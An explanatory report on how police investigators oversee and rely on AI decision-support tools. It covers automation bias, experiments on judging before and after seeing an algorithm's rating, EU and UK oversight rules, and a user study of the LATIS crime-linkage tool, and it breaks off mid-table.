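# Human oversight and trust in AI tools for criminal investigation

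## The tools, their users, and what oversight and trust mean

Police forces use artificial intelligence to search photographs and fingerprints, find links between crimes, sort the contents of phones and computers, and draft reports. Most of this is decision-support software, which ranks, flags, summarises or drafts but leaves the decision to an investigator (a detective, officer or crime analyst). Investigators usually have no training in how the software works. The problem of human oversight is whether they can catch its mistakes, and the problem of trust is when they should believe its output.

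In an ordinary case, two men might rob a corner shop. Officers stop one of them a few streets away and seize his phone. The other escapes, but a camera above the till has recorded his face. The detective submits a still from the footage for a search against custody photographs and gets back twenty faces ranked by likeness. One program produces a one-page summary of the phone's messages, showing whom its owner was in touch with that week. Another turns the sound from an officer's body-worn camera into a draft report, which the detective corrects and signs. She has to decide whether the face ranked third is worth a visit, whether the summary leaves out an important message, and whether the draft describes what the officer saw. Her reading of one output can also affect how she treats the others. If the face ranked third belongs to a man called Daniel, a text from "D" will look like confirmation,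 and the draft may end up stating that police identified him.

### What goes in and what comes out

| Family of tool | Input | Output | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | A picture of an unknown person (the probe image) | A ranked list of possible matches (the candidate list) | Whom to look into |
| Fingerprint search | A mark from a crime scene | A candidate list of stored prints | Which prints an examiner should compare with the mark |
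| Crime linkage | A coded description of an offence: place, time, method | Other offences, ranked by resemblance | Whether to treat several crimes as one series |
| Search and summary of digital evidence | Phones, computers, online accounts, case files | Hits, categories, timelines, maps, summaries | What to read and what to follow up |
| Report drafting | Recordings, notes, transcripts | A draft in ordinary prose | What goes on the record under an officer's name |

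Face and fingerprint searches work in much the same way. The software reduces a face to a string of numbers, or a fingerprint to the positions where its ridges end or fork, and measures how similar the result is to each stored record. Crime-linkage tools also rank by similarity, but they compare descriptions that people typed in, so a burglary may never appear in the results if nobody recorded how the burglar got in.

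Tools for digital evidence vary most. Some only recognise material that police have seen before. British forces, for example, check indecent images of children against the national Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), according to *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse*, an April 2026 report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. The software sorts images already in the database into their severity categories, while specialist officers try to find the children in new ones.

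Other tools sort text that nobody has seen before. *The National Police Lab AI* (Bex, 2023) describes several that the Dutch police have developed with universities. One classifier labels complaints about online sellers "paid" or "not paid", which is difficult because both kinds of complainant write mainly about goods that never came. In technology-assisted review, an investigator judges whether documents are relevant, one at a time, and the program uses those judgments to choose which documents to show next. Commercial platforms do more than sort text. Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones* describes a March 2026 demonstration by the Israeli company Cellebrite, whose product maps a phone's movements, flags when two regular contacts stop calling each other, and searches for contradictions between witness statements. A seller's demonstration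 does not establish how often the product is right.

Report drafting differs from the other tools' tasks because it produces new sentences instead of ranking results. A doubtful face in a candidate list comes with a score and nineteen other candidates, but a doubtful sentence in a fluent report looks like the sentences around it.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A similarity score is the number a tool uses to rate how alike two items are. The threshold is the score above which the tool reports a candidate.

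Suppose the tool compares the detective's still with 1,000 custody photographs, one of which shows the robber. His photograph scores 0.78. Two strangers who look like him score 0.81 and 0.74, and everyone else scores below 0.70. With the threshold at 0.70, the detective gets three names, and two of them are false positives, people the tool reports who are not the robber. At 0.80 she gets one name, which looks more decisive but belongs to a stranger. The tool now misses the robber, which is a false negative (a true match that it fails to report), and at 0.85 it returns no names.

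The stranger's score of 0.81 does not mean there is an 81% chance that he is the robber. In this example the chance is zero. The score also doesn't show whether the robber is in the database. If he has never been in custody, a threshold of 0.70 still returns the same two strangers. A larger database produces more false matches: if it held 100,000 photographs and lookalikes occurred at the same rate, about 200 strangers would pass the 0.70 threshold. Some systems use no threshold and return the top twenty or fifty candidates, whether or not the right person is among them.

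A phone search makes the same two errors, but the false negatives are much harder to notice. A message that the software marks as irrelevant may be the one that gives the suspect an alibi, and an investigator who reads only the hits will never see it. People also select evidence this way without software. One officer interviewed for *A Ronin Without a Master* (2025), a study of 13 police officers in England and Wales, admitted that they sometimes report only the phone mast that covers the place of interest, even if fifty others do not.

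### Why investigators cannot simply decline

A detective who distrusts these tools might prefer to read the contents of a phone herself. She can still do this for a short run of messages, but mostly can't for a whole investigation. The best recent figures on why come from England and Wales.

Digital evidence was present in over 90% of cases in England by 2020, according to a police chiefs' figure cited in *What you say in the lab, stays in the lab*, a 2024 study by Ng, James and Bull of the specialists who extract such evidence. An average fraud case now contains over four million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* of July 2026. At ten seconds per document, one person would need more than six years of full-time work to read them. The largest case at the Serious Fraud Office contains 48 million documents, as Computer Weekly reported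 from an official review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher.

Police also cannot lawfully ignore the mass of material they have. Investigators must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect, and police must list the relevant material that the prosecution does not plan to use. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) sets out these duties, which exist because earlier failures to reveal such material helped to convict innocent people. Sir Brian Leveson, who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, said that no police officer, prosecutor or defence lawyer could go through all the material in a case, according to Law360's *Leveson Warns Justice System Faces Disaster Without AI* (March 2026).

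British police also have long queues of digital devices waiting to be examined. Over 20,000 were waiting in February 2026, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*. Four years earlier, HMICFRS's *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* had counted over 25,000, with some devices left out. In some forces an examination takes up to two years. One force allowed investigators to submit only one phone at a time, and the next might have to wait twelve months. HMICFRS calls such delays unacceptable because an unexamined phone may hold pictures of a child whom nobody has yet protected. Demand is still rising. Referrals of online child sexual abuse to police forces rose from 12,469 in 2023 to 20,704 in 2024, and some investigators had 54 active cases at once, according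 to Police Professional's *Forces struggling to keep pace with rising online child sexual abuse* (2026). The state forensic laboratory in Kerala, India, also has a backlog. It receives devices from nearly 8,000 cases a year and reports on 3,000 at most, according to sources there cited in The New Indian Express' *Kerala Forensic lab overburdened, case backlog crosses 10k* (November 2026).

The material itself harms the people who view it. *Ongoing Exposure to Distressing Material is Associated with Worsening Mental Health* (2026) followed 21 British law enforcement staff from recruitment through their first 18 months of work with distressing content. Across 63 interviews, the staff reported increasing reactions consistent with post-traumatic stress, depression and burnout. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the findings match what the 16 specialists told Ng and colleagues.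 One of those specialists had known a colleague who held rosary beads while grading images. The case for software here is strong and fairly simple, because officers need not study the images that the database recognises.

Finally, detectives often use tools that someone else chose, and this will become more common. Inspectors have criticised forces that failed to upload all their images to CAID, because every gap weakens the matching for everyone. The Home Office announced that a new national centre, PoliceAI, would pilot automatic summaries of digital material, aiming to provide them to all forces in 2027. It also accepted a recommendation to buy police technology centrally. The government behind that plan has since left office, so the timetable may slip.

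None of this shows that the tools are accurate. The Home Office says officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure work and case files that prosecutors later marked for no further action, but that figure doesn't measure how much time software would save. Heavy workloads make the tools attractive but also hard to supervise, because an investigator with 54 cases has very little time to check an output.

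### Oversight, reliance and the trouble with "more trust"

In this report, human oversight means a person's real ability to understand, question, override or stop a tool's output before it has effects. A detective who signs a tool's draft report without the recording or the time to replay it lacks that ability, so the signature does not count as oversight.

Official language can blur the difference between controlling an AI tool and reviewing the material it processes. According to the Home Office's summary, Fisher's review calls for AI in disclosure to be "always under human control". In a commentary published in 2026 by SCL, a society for computers and law, a law firm interprets the same reforms as the first official approval for prosecutors to identify relevant and disclosable material without any human review. Both descriptions could be accurate, because someone can choose the search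 settings, test samples and halt the process without reading the message that mattered. Whether that is enough oversight depends on how good the samples are and how serious the consequences of missing a message would be.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and the two don't always match. A detective may distrust a summary but use it anyway because the interview starts in an hour. Only the reliance can be judged afterwards, and it falls into four categories.

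| | Investigator accepts the output | Investigator rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Appropriate reliance: the detective follows up the robber's name | Disuse: she drops the robber's name |
| **Tool is wrong** | The error passes, often through automation bias: she pursues a stranger | Appropriate reliance: the error stops with her |

Appropriate reliance takes up two cells of the table because it means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Disuse means rejecting a right output. Automation bias is a tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, and so to miss its errors or overlook contrary evidence. It is a common reason people accept a wrong output (the bottom-left cell), though a careful person can do the same if nothing on the screen hints at the mistake. Nobody knows at the time whether the output is right. For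 a long summary, the table applies sentence by sentence, since nine statements may be right and the tenth wrong.

Even within a small group, some officers over-trust digital evidence and others avoid it. Among the 13 officers in *A Ronin Without a Master*, one put the reliability of digital evidence at "probably 100%", while another described colleagues who put digital leads in the "too difficult box". They were talking about digital evidence generally, not AI, but the same people will handle AI outputs.

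Disuse can also look like sound professional judgement. Bex reports a Dutch study of a program that predicts the route of a fleeing suspect. Experienced dispatchers followed its advice only when it matched their own intuition, and explanations hardly changed that. Used this way, the program changes no decisions, because dispatchers ignore it in the cases where it could help, when their intuition is wrong and the prediction is right.

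Raising investigators' trust in the tools across the board is the wrong target, because it leads them to accept more wrong outputs as well as more right ones. The aim is to help them tell the two apart, and then to decide which mistake is worse for the task. If a tool produces 100 outputs and 90 are right, a detective who accepts them all makes 90 correct calls and lets ten errors through. A colleague who checks them might accept 80 of the right outputs and reject eight of the wrong ones. He makes only 88 correct calls and loses ten good leads, but he lets only two errors through. If each error puts a stranger at risk of wrongful arrest, most people would prefer the colleague's record. If the outputs only suggest which of a thousand invoices to read first, accepting them all is good enough.

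Checking a tool's output also takes time. Dutch analysts tested a tool that identified fraudulent web shops with about 90% accuracy in an informal evaluation. They found it useful, but Bex quotes the remark "I have to check the website myself anyway". If a proper check takes as long as doing the job by hand, the tool saves time only when people skip the check.

### Who else relies on the output

The detective is the first of several people who rely on a tool's output. Her supervisor decides, based on her account, whether to send officers to carry out a search or an arrest. A disclosure officer examines the retained material and lists what the prosecution will not use, and the prosecutor uses those lists to decide what to inspect and what the defence should see. If the tool mislabels a message at the start, they all rely on that label, usually without seeing the score or the doubt that came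 with it.

In principle, the defence lawyer is the one with a motive to look for mistakes. Officers in *A Ronin Without a Master* said that defence lawyers seldom do this with digital evidence, and that barristers contest how police handled a device but not what the data means. One officer thought that four or five simple questions would be enough to get quite a bit of such evidence thrown out. But the defence has limited means to ask such questions. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee describes defence experts as few, underfunded and worse paid than prosecution experts.

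Judges and jurors are the last to see a tool's output and the furthest from its source. Officers described jurors' eyes glazing over at evidence about phone masts. A specialist who spoke to Ng and colleagues worried about having to defend a program's count of images in court with no explanation except that "the computer did it". The officers also said that suspects who see digital evidence in interview frequently plead guilty early, in which case no jury examines the output.

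## Dividing the work between investigator and machine

Before a police force can supervise a tool, somebody has to decide which steps of the investigation the tool performs and which a person keeps. A force can easily make this decision by accident. If a program opens on a ranked list of suspects, the detective starts by reacting to the program's output, whether or not anyone at the force intended this.

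Most designs use one or more of four arrangements. The machine can produce an answer for a person to review, or the person can judge first and then see the machine's answer. The machine can also filter a large body of material and leave the remainder to a person. In the fourth arrangement, two people check the same output independently.

### The machine proposes and a person reviews

In government, an official usually sees a program's rating and then decides whether to accept it, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). The paper's example is RisCanvi, software that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. It shows an official its rating with two buttons, one to confirm the rating and one to change it. Officials disagree with the rating 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates high-risk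 reoffend.

That contrast is a little unfair to the officials. The 3.2% covers every rating, including the low ones, and "high risk" could mean well above average without meaning more likely than not. But the screen doesn't show the 18%, so officials probably don't know it. They can also agree with a rating in one click but need a colleague to validate any change, which is reason enough to expect a lot of agreement.

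Having a person review the machine's output takes little staff time, because the reviewer deals only with what the machine puts forward. The typical failure is anchoring, in which the reviewer starts from the machine's answer and adjusts it too little. Reviewers can also agree selectively. In an experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues summarise, people followed an algorithm more often when it rated a Black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk. A police force therefore can't assume that a human reviewer will remove a tool's bias. Review works best when the person can check the output against its source in seconds, for example by comparing one line of a transcript with the recording.

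### The person judges first

To avoid anchoring, an investigator can study the evidence and record a view before the tool's answer appears. Agudo and colleagues tested this order in two experiments that imitated RisCanvi's screen.

The first experiment involved 150 Spanish adults recruited online. Each read three criminal cases (a homicide, a threat and a trespass) with seven witness statements per case, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half the participants saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others judged first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

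In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of participants who judged before seeing its rating were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. After the judge-first group saw the wrong rating, the number who were correct fell from 49 of 74 to 32. The AI-first group scored 34.2% at the same step, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's wrong rating. Another 67 chose "medium", the option between the AI's answer and the correct one. For a detective, choosing the middle option can be sensible if it leads her to re-examine the evidence, but it does harm if a solid alibi is downgraded to a "maybe" and nobody checks it again.

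The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and only the clearest statements, five per case. The AI was wrong in three cases. This time participants gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100:

| When the AI was wrong | Judged before seeing the AI | Judged after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statements pointed to innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Statements pointed to guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |

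So a wrong rating shifted people's judgments by about ten points, even in cases they could easily have resolved alone. The two groups again did about equally badly at the confirm-or-change step, where 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group got all three of these cases right.

In the first experiment, people who judged the cases before seeing the AI's rating were less accurate when the AI was right. Of these people, 35.1% judged both cases correctly, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen the rating. The second experiment, which was larger and used a finer scale, found no such significant difference.

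Other studies that Agudo and colleagues review give more support to judging before seeing the AI's advice. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they gave one estimate before seeing the algorithm's estimate and another afterward. In an experiment on choosing meals by their carbohydrate content, people who judged first followed wrong AI advice less often, though they still followed some of it.

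All this evidence comes from artificial tasks, and Agudo's participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike, but a detective who knows the case may well stick to her judgment more firmly. The safest reading is that judging before seeing the machine's output produces a more independent first judgment but doesn't guarantee a better final one. The software should therefore lock the first judgment and store it in the audit trail, so that the only opinion formed without the machine's influence isn't lost when the detective changes her mind.

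This order is slow because the investigator does the whole job before the machine repeats it. It suits a few important decisions but is impractical for four million documents.

### The machine filters and a person examines what is left

Filtering saves the most labour, but it typically fails by missing a relevant item, such as an alibi message that nobody opens. Forces can sample the discarded items, but a small sample can easily give false reassurance. Suppose a tool discards 9,500 messages, ten of which matter. An investigator who reads 200 of them at random has about an 80% chance of finding none of the ten. She would do better to add a targeted check, such as reading every message from the night of the crime, regardless of how the tool classified it.

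Developers can also set the filter to discard less. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, describe a British system that runs several models for the same kind of criminal activity, so that one can catch what another misses. This probably produces more false alarms, and one investigator interviewed for the paper already complained that an existing tool produced too many.

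### Two people check independently

A second reviewer roughly doubles the work of a check. If each reviewer misses one false match in five, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. But the misses are seldom unrelated. A second reviewer who knows what the first decided is anchored by that decision. Keeping the reviewers apart removes this influence, but the likeness that fools one is still apt to fool the other, because a face search picks out strangers who resemble the person in the probe image.

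Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person decide, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle any difference between them. This takes less work than checking everything twice, because only disagreements need another person. But when the investigator and the tool make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the third party doesn't catch it.

### What investigators want from the division

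Nowack and colleagues interviewed 12 criminal investigators from three teams at one British law enforcement agency. The teams deal with one type of crime, which the researchers are not allowed to name. The agency did not allow recordings, so the researchers drew 827 separate requirements from notes. The AI tool's purpose is also confidential. The published findings cover the qualities the tool needs and the jobs people should keep.

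The investigators worried about speed but put accuracy first. One would accept a slower tool if it was more accurate, and defined accuracy as understanding context the way a human can. Another wanted the tool to show when its results were uncertain. Nowack and colleagues propose a confidence score with a short written justification. The score could use the "probability yardstick", a scale of phrases for intelligence work that runs from "remote chance" to "almost certain". A low score is useful because it prompts the investigator to check other sources. A similarity score can't serve as a confidence score because it is not a probability.

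The investigators expected people to keep four roles:

- Investigators check inputs that the tool may misread, especially where the meaning depends on context.
- They validate outputs before anyone uses them, and can still make a decision by hand.
- They help the tool adapt, by updating its categories when offending or government guidance changes and by explaining their corrections.
- Technical staff monitor its performance. The investigators' suggestions for how often ranged from monthly to yearly.

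These are the wishes of a dozen people, and nobody has yet shown that the resulting division works. The investigators assumed that a person who checks an output will catch its mistakes, which Agudo's results put in doubt. Nowack and colleagues expect learning from corrections to reduce bias, but if officers correct the tool selectively, it will learn their prejudices along with their expertise. All four roles also take time. The same investigators said that working at pace was already their main difficulty, so the division won't happen in practice unless their force gives them hours to do these jobs.

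### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most detailed rules. It attaches oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many law-enforcement tools. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
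- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a police force, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Stricter rules cover remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. A search on a still from a security camera fits that description. Under Article 14, the force may not act on the resulting identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. One of them can be the person who ran the search, according to an explanatory recital of the Act reproduced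 by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This reduces the staff needed but makes the check less independent. The two-person rule also does not apply to law enforcement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A member state can therefore remove the check for its police, who are among the people most likely to need it.

Article 26 adds conditions for retrospective searches, which use recorded footage. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, police need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the data linked to it. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, so a detective who has a burglar's face on camera but no name can probably search without it. Police must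 record every search in the case file, and they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match.

The effect of a rule against arresting someone "solely" on the basis of a facial recognition match depends on how that word is interpreted. Two officers who compare the same pair of faces and agree have added their opinions, but those opinions rest on the same likeness. Requiring corroboration from another source before an arrest is the sounder practice.

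None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this class of system because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers copies sold later if the model and design are the same. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A police force that buys an established face-search product today could lawfully use it until that date without meeting the Act's oversight requirements.

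The Act does not cover British police. Their nearest equivalent is the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing*, which all the council's members endorsed on 28 September 2023. Developers and users of police AI must give "due regard" to its principles. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, these call for AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust, and make chief constables and elected police and crime commissioners responsible for upholding them.

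"Due regard" is a much weaker duty than a ban on acting without two checks. The council has promised in *Policing will always use artificial intelligence responsibly* that a trained human officer will always make the final decisions. RisCanvi's officials make the final decisions too, so the promise doesn't establish how much the officer contributes. Outside scrutiny is also limited. The College of Policing's *Governance* (2026), guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls independent scrutiny vital but advisory, and leaves the decision to deploy a tool with the chief constable.

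### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind rest on a mistaken assumption. In the 2021 draft of his article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume people can reliably provide it, but the evidence suggests they can't. Agudo and colleagues take a related point from his work, that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is accurate is harder than making one's own.

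His second criticism is that requiring a safeguard that doesn't work makes matters worse, because it gives agencies a "false sense of security" about adopting a faulty tool. When the tool errs, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. The published version, Green (2022), therefore proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public must then be able to review that justification democratically, and the agency may adopt the tool only if the justification is approved.

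One reply is that human oversight was never expected to do everything. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, practitioners say oversight depends on the overseer's AI literacy, training and authority. An opinion piece in FedScoop, an American government technology outlet, warns that a reviewer can formally comply with the rules without having the time or information to challenge the system. This reply supports oversight under good conditions, but it doesn't help much with the detective who has 54 cases.

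Another reply is to test whether oversight works instead of assuming it does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out ways to judge compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight is effective. The choice matters because a screen that lets an official confirm or change a rating could pass a checklist but fail an experiment that counted the errors officials caught. This reply concedes much of Green's case, because in his first stage he asks for evidence that the oversight works.

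A third answer comes partly from Green's own research with Chen, in which people did best when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm. If performance depends on the order of work, the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Investigators also have an advantage over officials who predict reoffending because they can often check an output directly, for example by reading a message that a tool flagged. But having the evidence does not guarantee a sound judgment, since a wrong rating swayed Agudo's participants even with five clear witness statements in front of them.

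Green's criticism is strongest where a person only confirms what a machine proposes, and much weaker where the person forms an independent view or can check the source. It means that having an officer review every output is no reason to buy a tool until someone has measured what the reviews catch, but it doesn't show that forces should remove the person. Current British plans only partly meet his demands. According to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), PoliceAI will test tools for forces and publish a register of those in use, with the risks and the checks made beforehand. This would supply some of the evidence he calls for, but it would not give the public a vote on whether to adopt a tool.

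### One burglary, step by step

Suppose someone forces the back window of a house at night and takes a laptop and some jewellery. A doorbell camera across the road records a face, and a crime-scene officer finds a fingerprint on the window frame. Two weeks later a man tries to sell the laptop, and police seize his phone. The allocation below is one reasonable way to divide the work in a force with enough staff to provide a second reviewer. People spend their time mainly on the steps that could lead to arresting the wrong person, and they use the machine most freely on the phone, where reading everything is impractical.

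| Step | The tool's part | What people keep | Cost and main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the offence | Transcribes the officer's notes and fills in the form | The officer who attended checks the time, place and method of entry | A few minutes; a wrong entry spoils later searches |
| Finding linked burglaries | Ranks past offences by resemblance | An analyst first notes which features are distinctive, then reads the ranking and decides whether there is a series | Some analyst time; common methods can make unrelated crimes look linked |
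| Searching the doorbell image | Returns a candidate list | Two trained reviewers compare the faces separately, without seeing each other's answers | Double the review time; a lookalike may fool both |
| Searching the fingerprint | Returns a candidate list | An examiner records the mark's features before seeing any candidate, and a second examiner checks the result | Scarce specialist time; the second examiner may defer to the first |
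| Reading the phone | Sorts messages and flags likely relevant ones | The detective reads the flagged messages, everything from the night of the burglary and a sample of the rest | Several hours; an alibi may sit among the discarded messages |
| Deciding on an arrest | None | The detective sets out the evidence apart from the face match, and a supervisor decides | Possible delay; both may treat the match as settled |
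| Writing the report | Drafts from recordings and notes | The detective lists the key facts before opening the draft, then corrects it against the sources | Part of the time saved; a fluent error may survive |
| Monitoring the tools | Logs searches, outputs and changes | Technical staff review errors and overrides every month | Staff outside the case; nobody may act on what they find |

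## Designing the screen: a crime-linkage tool tested with its users

Whether people keep to a division of work like the one for the burglary depends partly on how the screen is designed. A busy analyst will probably check a ranking against the crime records if that takes one click, but may not if she has to log in to another database. In human-centred design, designers try to get such details right by studying how people do the job, building a prototype with their help, watching them use it and then revising it. One well-documented police example is LATIS, a tool for analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) who look for serious sexual offences that the same person may have committed.

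### Linking crimes by behaviour

Crime linkage means comparing where, when and how crimes happened to judge whether one person committed them. It is most useful when the offender left no DNA or fingerprints. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025) cites British research in which 6–10% of offenders accounted for more than half of crime. If police can link a prolific offender's crimes, they can pool the evidence from all of them. A false link misleads detectives into looking for one offender when there are two.

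The method assumes that each offender behaves consistently and differently from other offenders. A burglar who always forces the back window is consistent, but many burglars do the same, so a forced back window is weak evidence that two burglaries are linked.

Research supports both assumptions up to a point. *Linking serial sexual offences*, a 2019 study by several of the researchers who later worked on LATIS, measured how well behaviour separates linked pairs of crimes from unlinked ones. It calculated the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair looks more alike than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.86 overall but 0.79 for series that police had linked by DNA but not solved. A likely reason, given in the University of Birmingham's *Enhancing investigations with crime linkage*, is that offenders whom police have not caught, the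 people crime linkage is meant to find, behave less consistently than those they have.

The NCA's Serious Crime Analysis Section does crime linkage for the whole UK, using a database of around 37,000 sexual offences by strangers. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the manual method. An analyst studies one crime (the index offence) and lists the behaviours that the offender seems likely to repeat. She searches the database for other crimes that share them, reads the promising ones and decides whether any belong to the same series. The work is slow and often distressing, and analysts in earlier research worried that their search tools missed important links.

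### Building LATIS with the analysts

The researchers began with focus groups, where the analysts asked for an automated tool but wanted to see how it reached its predictions and to make the final decision themselves. The researchers then held workshops to design the tool and trained its models on the behaviour, timing and location of past offences. In later workshops, the analysts asked for a ranked list that showed what had contributed to each ranking. They also asked for the behavioural matrix, a grid they already made by hand to compare crimes. The senior leaders of the analysts' section approved the final design.

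The matrix is a good example of what this process can add. The analysts wanted it because they already checked links that way. A developer working alone might have shown only the prediction and an explanation of the model, because the matrix has nothing to do with the model.

Consultation has limits, though, because people can describe how they work now but can't easily predict how a new display will influence them. Some of the investigators Nowack and colleagues interviewed put ease of use above everything else, but a tool can be very easy to use and still lead people to the wrong answer. So designers also need to watch people use the prototype, preferably on real cases.

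### What the analyst sees

LATIS shows past crimes in order of their predicted probability of a link to the index offence. Each row has a number between 0 and 1, a horizontal bar of matching length and five coloured cells. The cells stand for:

- similarity of method (the offender's behaviour during the crime);
- distance between the two locations;
- time between the two crimes;
- difference in the time of day;
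- difference in the victims' ages.

The stronger a cell's colour, the more that feature contributed to the score. Suppose a crime scores 0.71, with a dark cell for distance and a pale one for method. The analyst can see that the score depends mainly on the short distance between the two crimes. If both happened outside the same busy railway station, she may decide that the short distance means very little.

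She should be careful with the 0.71, because Woodhams and colleagues call it a probability but don't report how many crimes with a given score turn out to be linked. *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* (Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a related model from an overlapping team and shows how such a number can arise. The team trained a program to place crimes by the same offender close together and crimes by different offenders about five units apart. They convert distance into a "probability" with the formula exp(−distance ÷ 3.33). Two crimes five units apart score 0.22, even though training treats that distance as far enough apart for unlinked crimes. The formula is a reasonable way to rank pairs, but it isn't based on a count of how many were really linked.

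An analyst can select a few crimes for closer comparison on a radar plot, a chart with one spoke for each of the five features. The plot shows percentiles, so a value of 95 for distance means the two crimes were closer together than 95% of pairs in the data. Values further from the centre always mean greater similarity.

The behavioural matrix opens in a separate window because a case typically has several dozen behaviours and sometimes over a hundred. Each row is a crime and each column a behaviour. A cell is coloured if the behaviour occurred and blank if it did not. The matrix shows no predictions, so the analyst can compare the crimes without relying on the model.

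That independence is only partial. The analyst fills the matrix with crimes that she picked from the ranked list, so a linked crime that the model ranked too low never reaches it. The matrix and the method score probably also draw on the same police records, so an error there would affect both. Blanks need particular care, because an analyst who reads every blank as an absence may reject a true link because a witness gave few details. In the version of the database that Zhan and colleagues used, about 91% of entries were zeros, and a zero could mean either that something did not happen or that nobody recorded it.

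### Testing it on real crimes

Six analysts, three of them senior, volunteered to test LATIS at the secure site where they work. They first attended an online workshop on the tool and received written instructions. Each then worked through real crime series that they did not know, one per session, while two researchers took notes. Four analysts completed three series and the other two completed two, for a total of 16 sessions, which typically lasted 75 to 120 minutes. Everyone took the series in the same order.

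An eye tracker recorded where on the screen the analysts looked, and the software logged each time they opened the matrix. After every session they filled in three questionnaires on the tool's usability. They could also consult their usual databases, as they would in a real case, but the eye tracker did not cover those.

The list showed only the top 20 crimes, so that it fitted on one screen, and always included at least one true link. Neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this. It was a sensible way to study how people use a list, but it was also a favourable test. The 2019 figure of 0.79 for unsolved series means that, on average, about a fifth of unlinked crimes would look more similar to the index offence than a true link does. In a database of 37,000 crimes, that is more than 7,000. Some true links will still rank near the top, and the newer models in LATIS may do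 better, but a real analyst will sometimes face a top 20 that contains no link at all. The study can't show whether she would recognise this or convince herself that the best-looking candidate was linked.

The study also had no comparison group working without LATIS, and Woodhams and colleagues did not measure whether the analysts' decisions were right. It therefore provides evidence about how people used the screen, but not about whether LATIS helped them find more links, make fewer mistakes or save time. The team that built the tool also evaluated it, and the NCA provided some of the funding.

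### What the analysts thought and where they looked

The analysts rated the tool highest for being easy to use and learn. Their views on its usefulness were mixed, especially on whether it made them more productive. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that the tool needs more work before wider use. This result is helpful to buyers because a demonstration clearly shows how easy a tool is to use, but very little about how useful it is.

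Scores on one of the questionnaires rose with each session. Woodhams and colleagues attribute this to growing familiarity, which is plausible, but the first series was also the most complex, and two of the six analysts missed the third session.

The analysts paid more attention to the crime's reference number than to any other part of the screen. They used it to find the full record in another database, as the researchers had hoped. But a long reference number takes several glances to copy, so copying may account for some of this attention.

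Geographical distance and similarity of method came next. The analysts knew these features best, but they also contributed most to the scores, so their cells would often have had the strongest colours. One analyst said that the colours drew attention to key information. Eye tracking can't separate the effect of the analysts' own priorities from the effect of the display.

Partway down the list, the analysts stopped looking at the probabilities but continued to inspect distance and method. They were apparently looking for promising crimes that the model had ranked low, which is a good habit for catching its mistakes. The study did not test whether seeing these features improved their decisions.

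### How often they checked

The analysts opened the behavioural matrix 279 times, and at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. The figures below give the number of openings and the total time the window stayed open.

| Analyst | First series | Second series | Third series |
|---|---|---|---|
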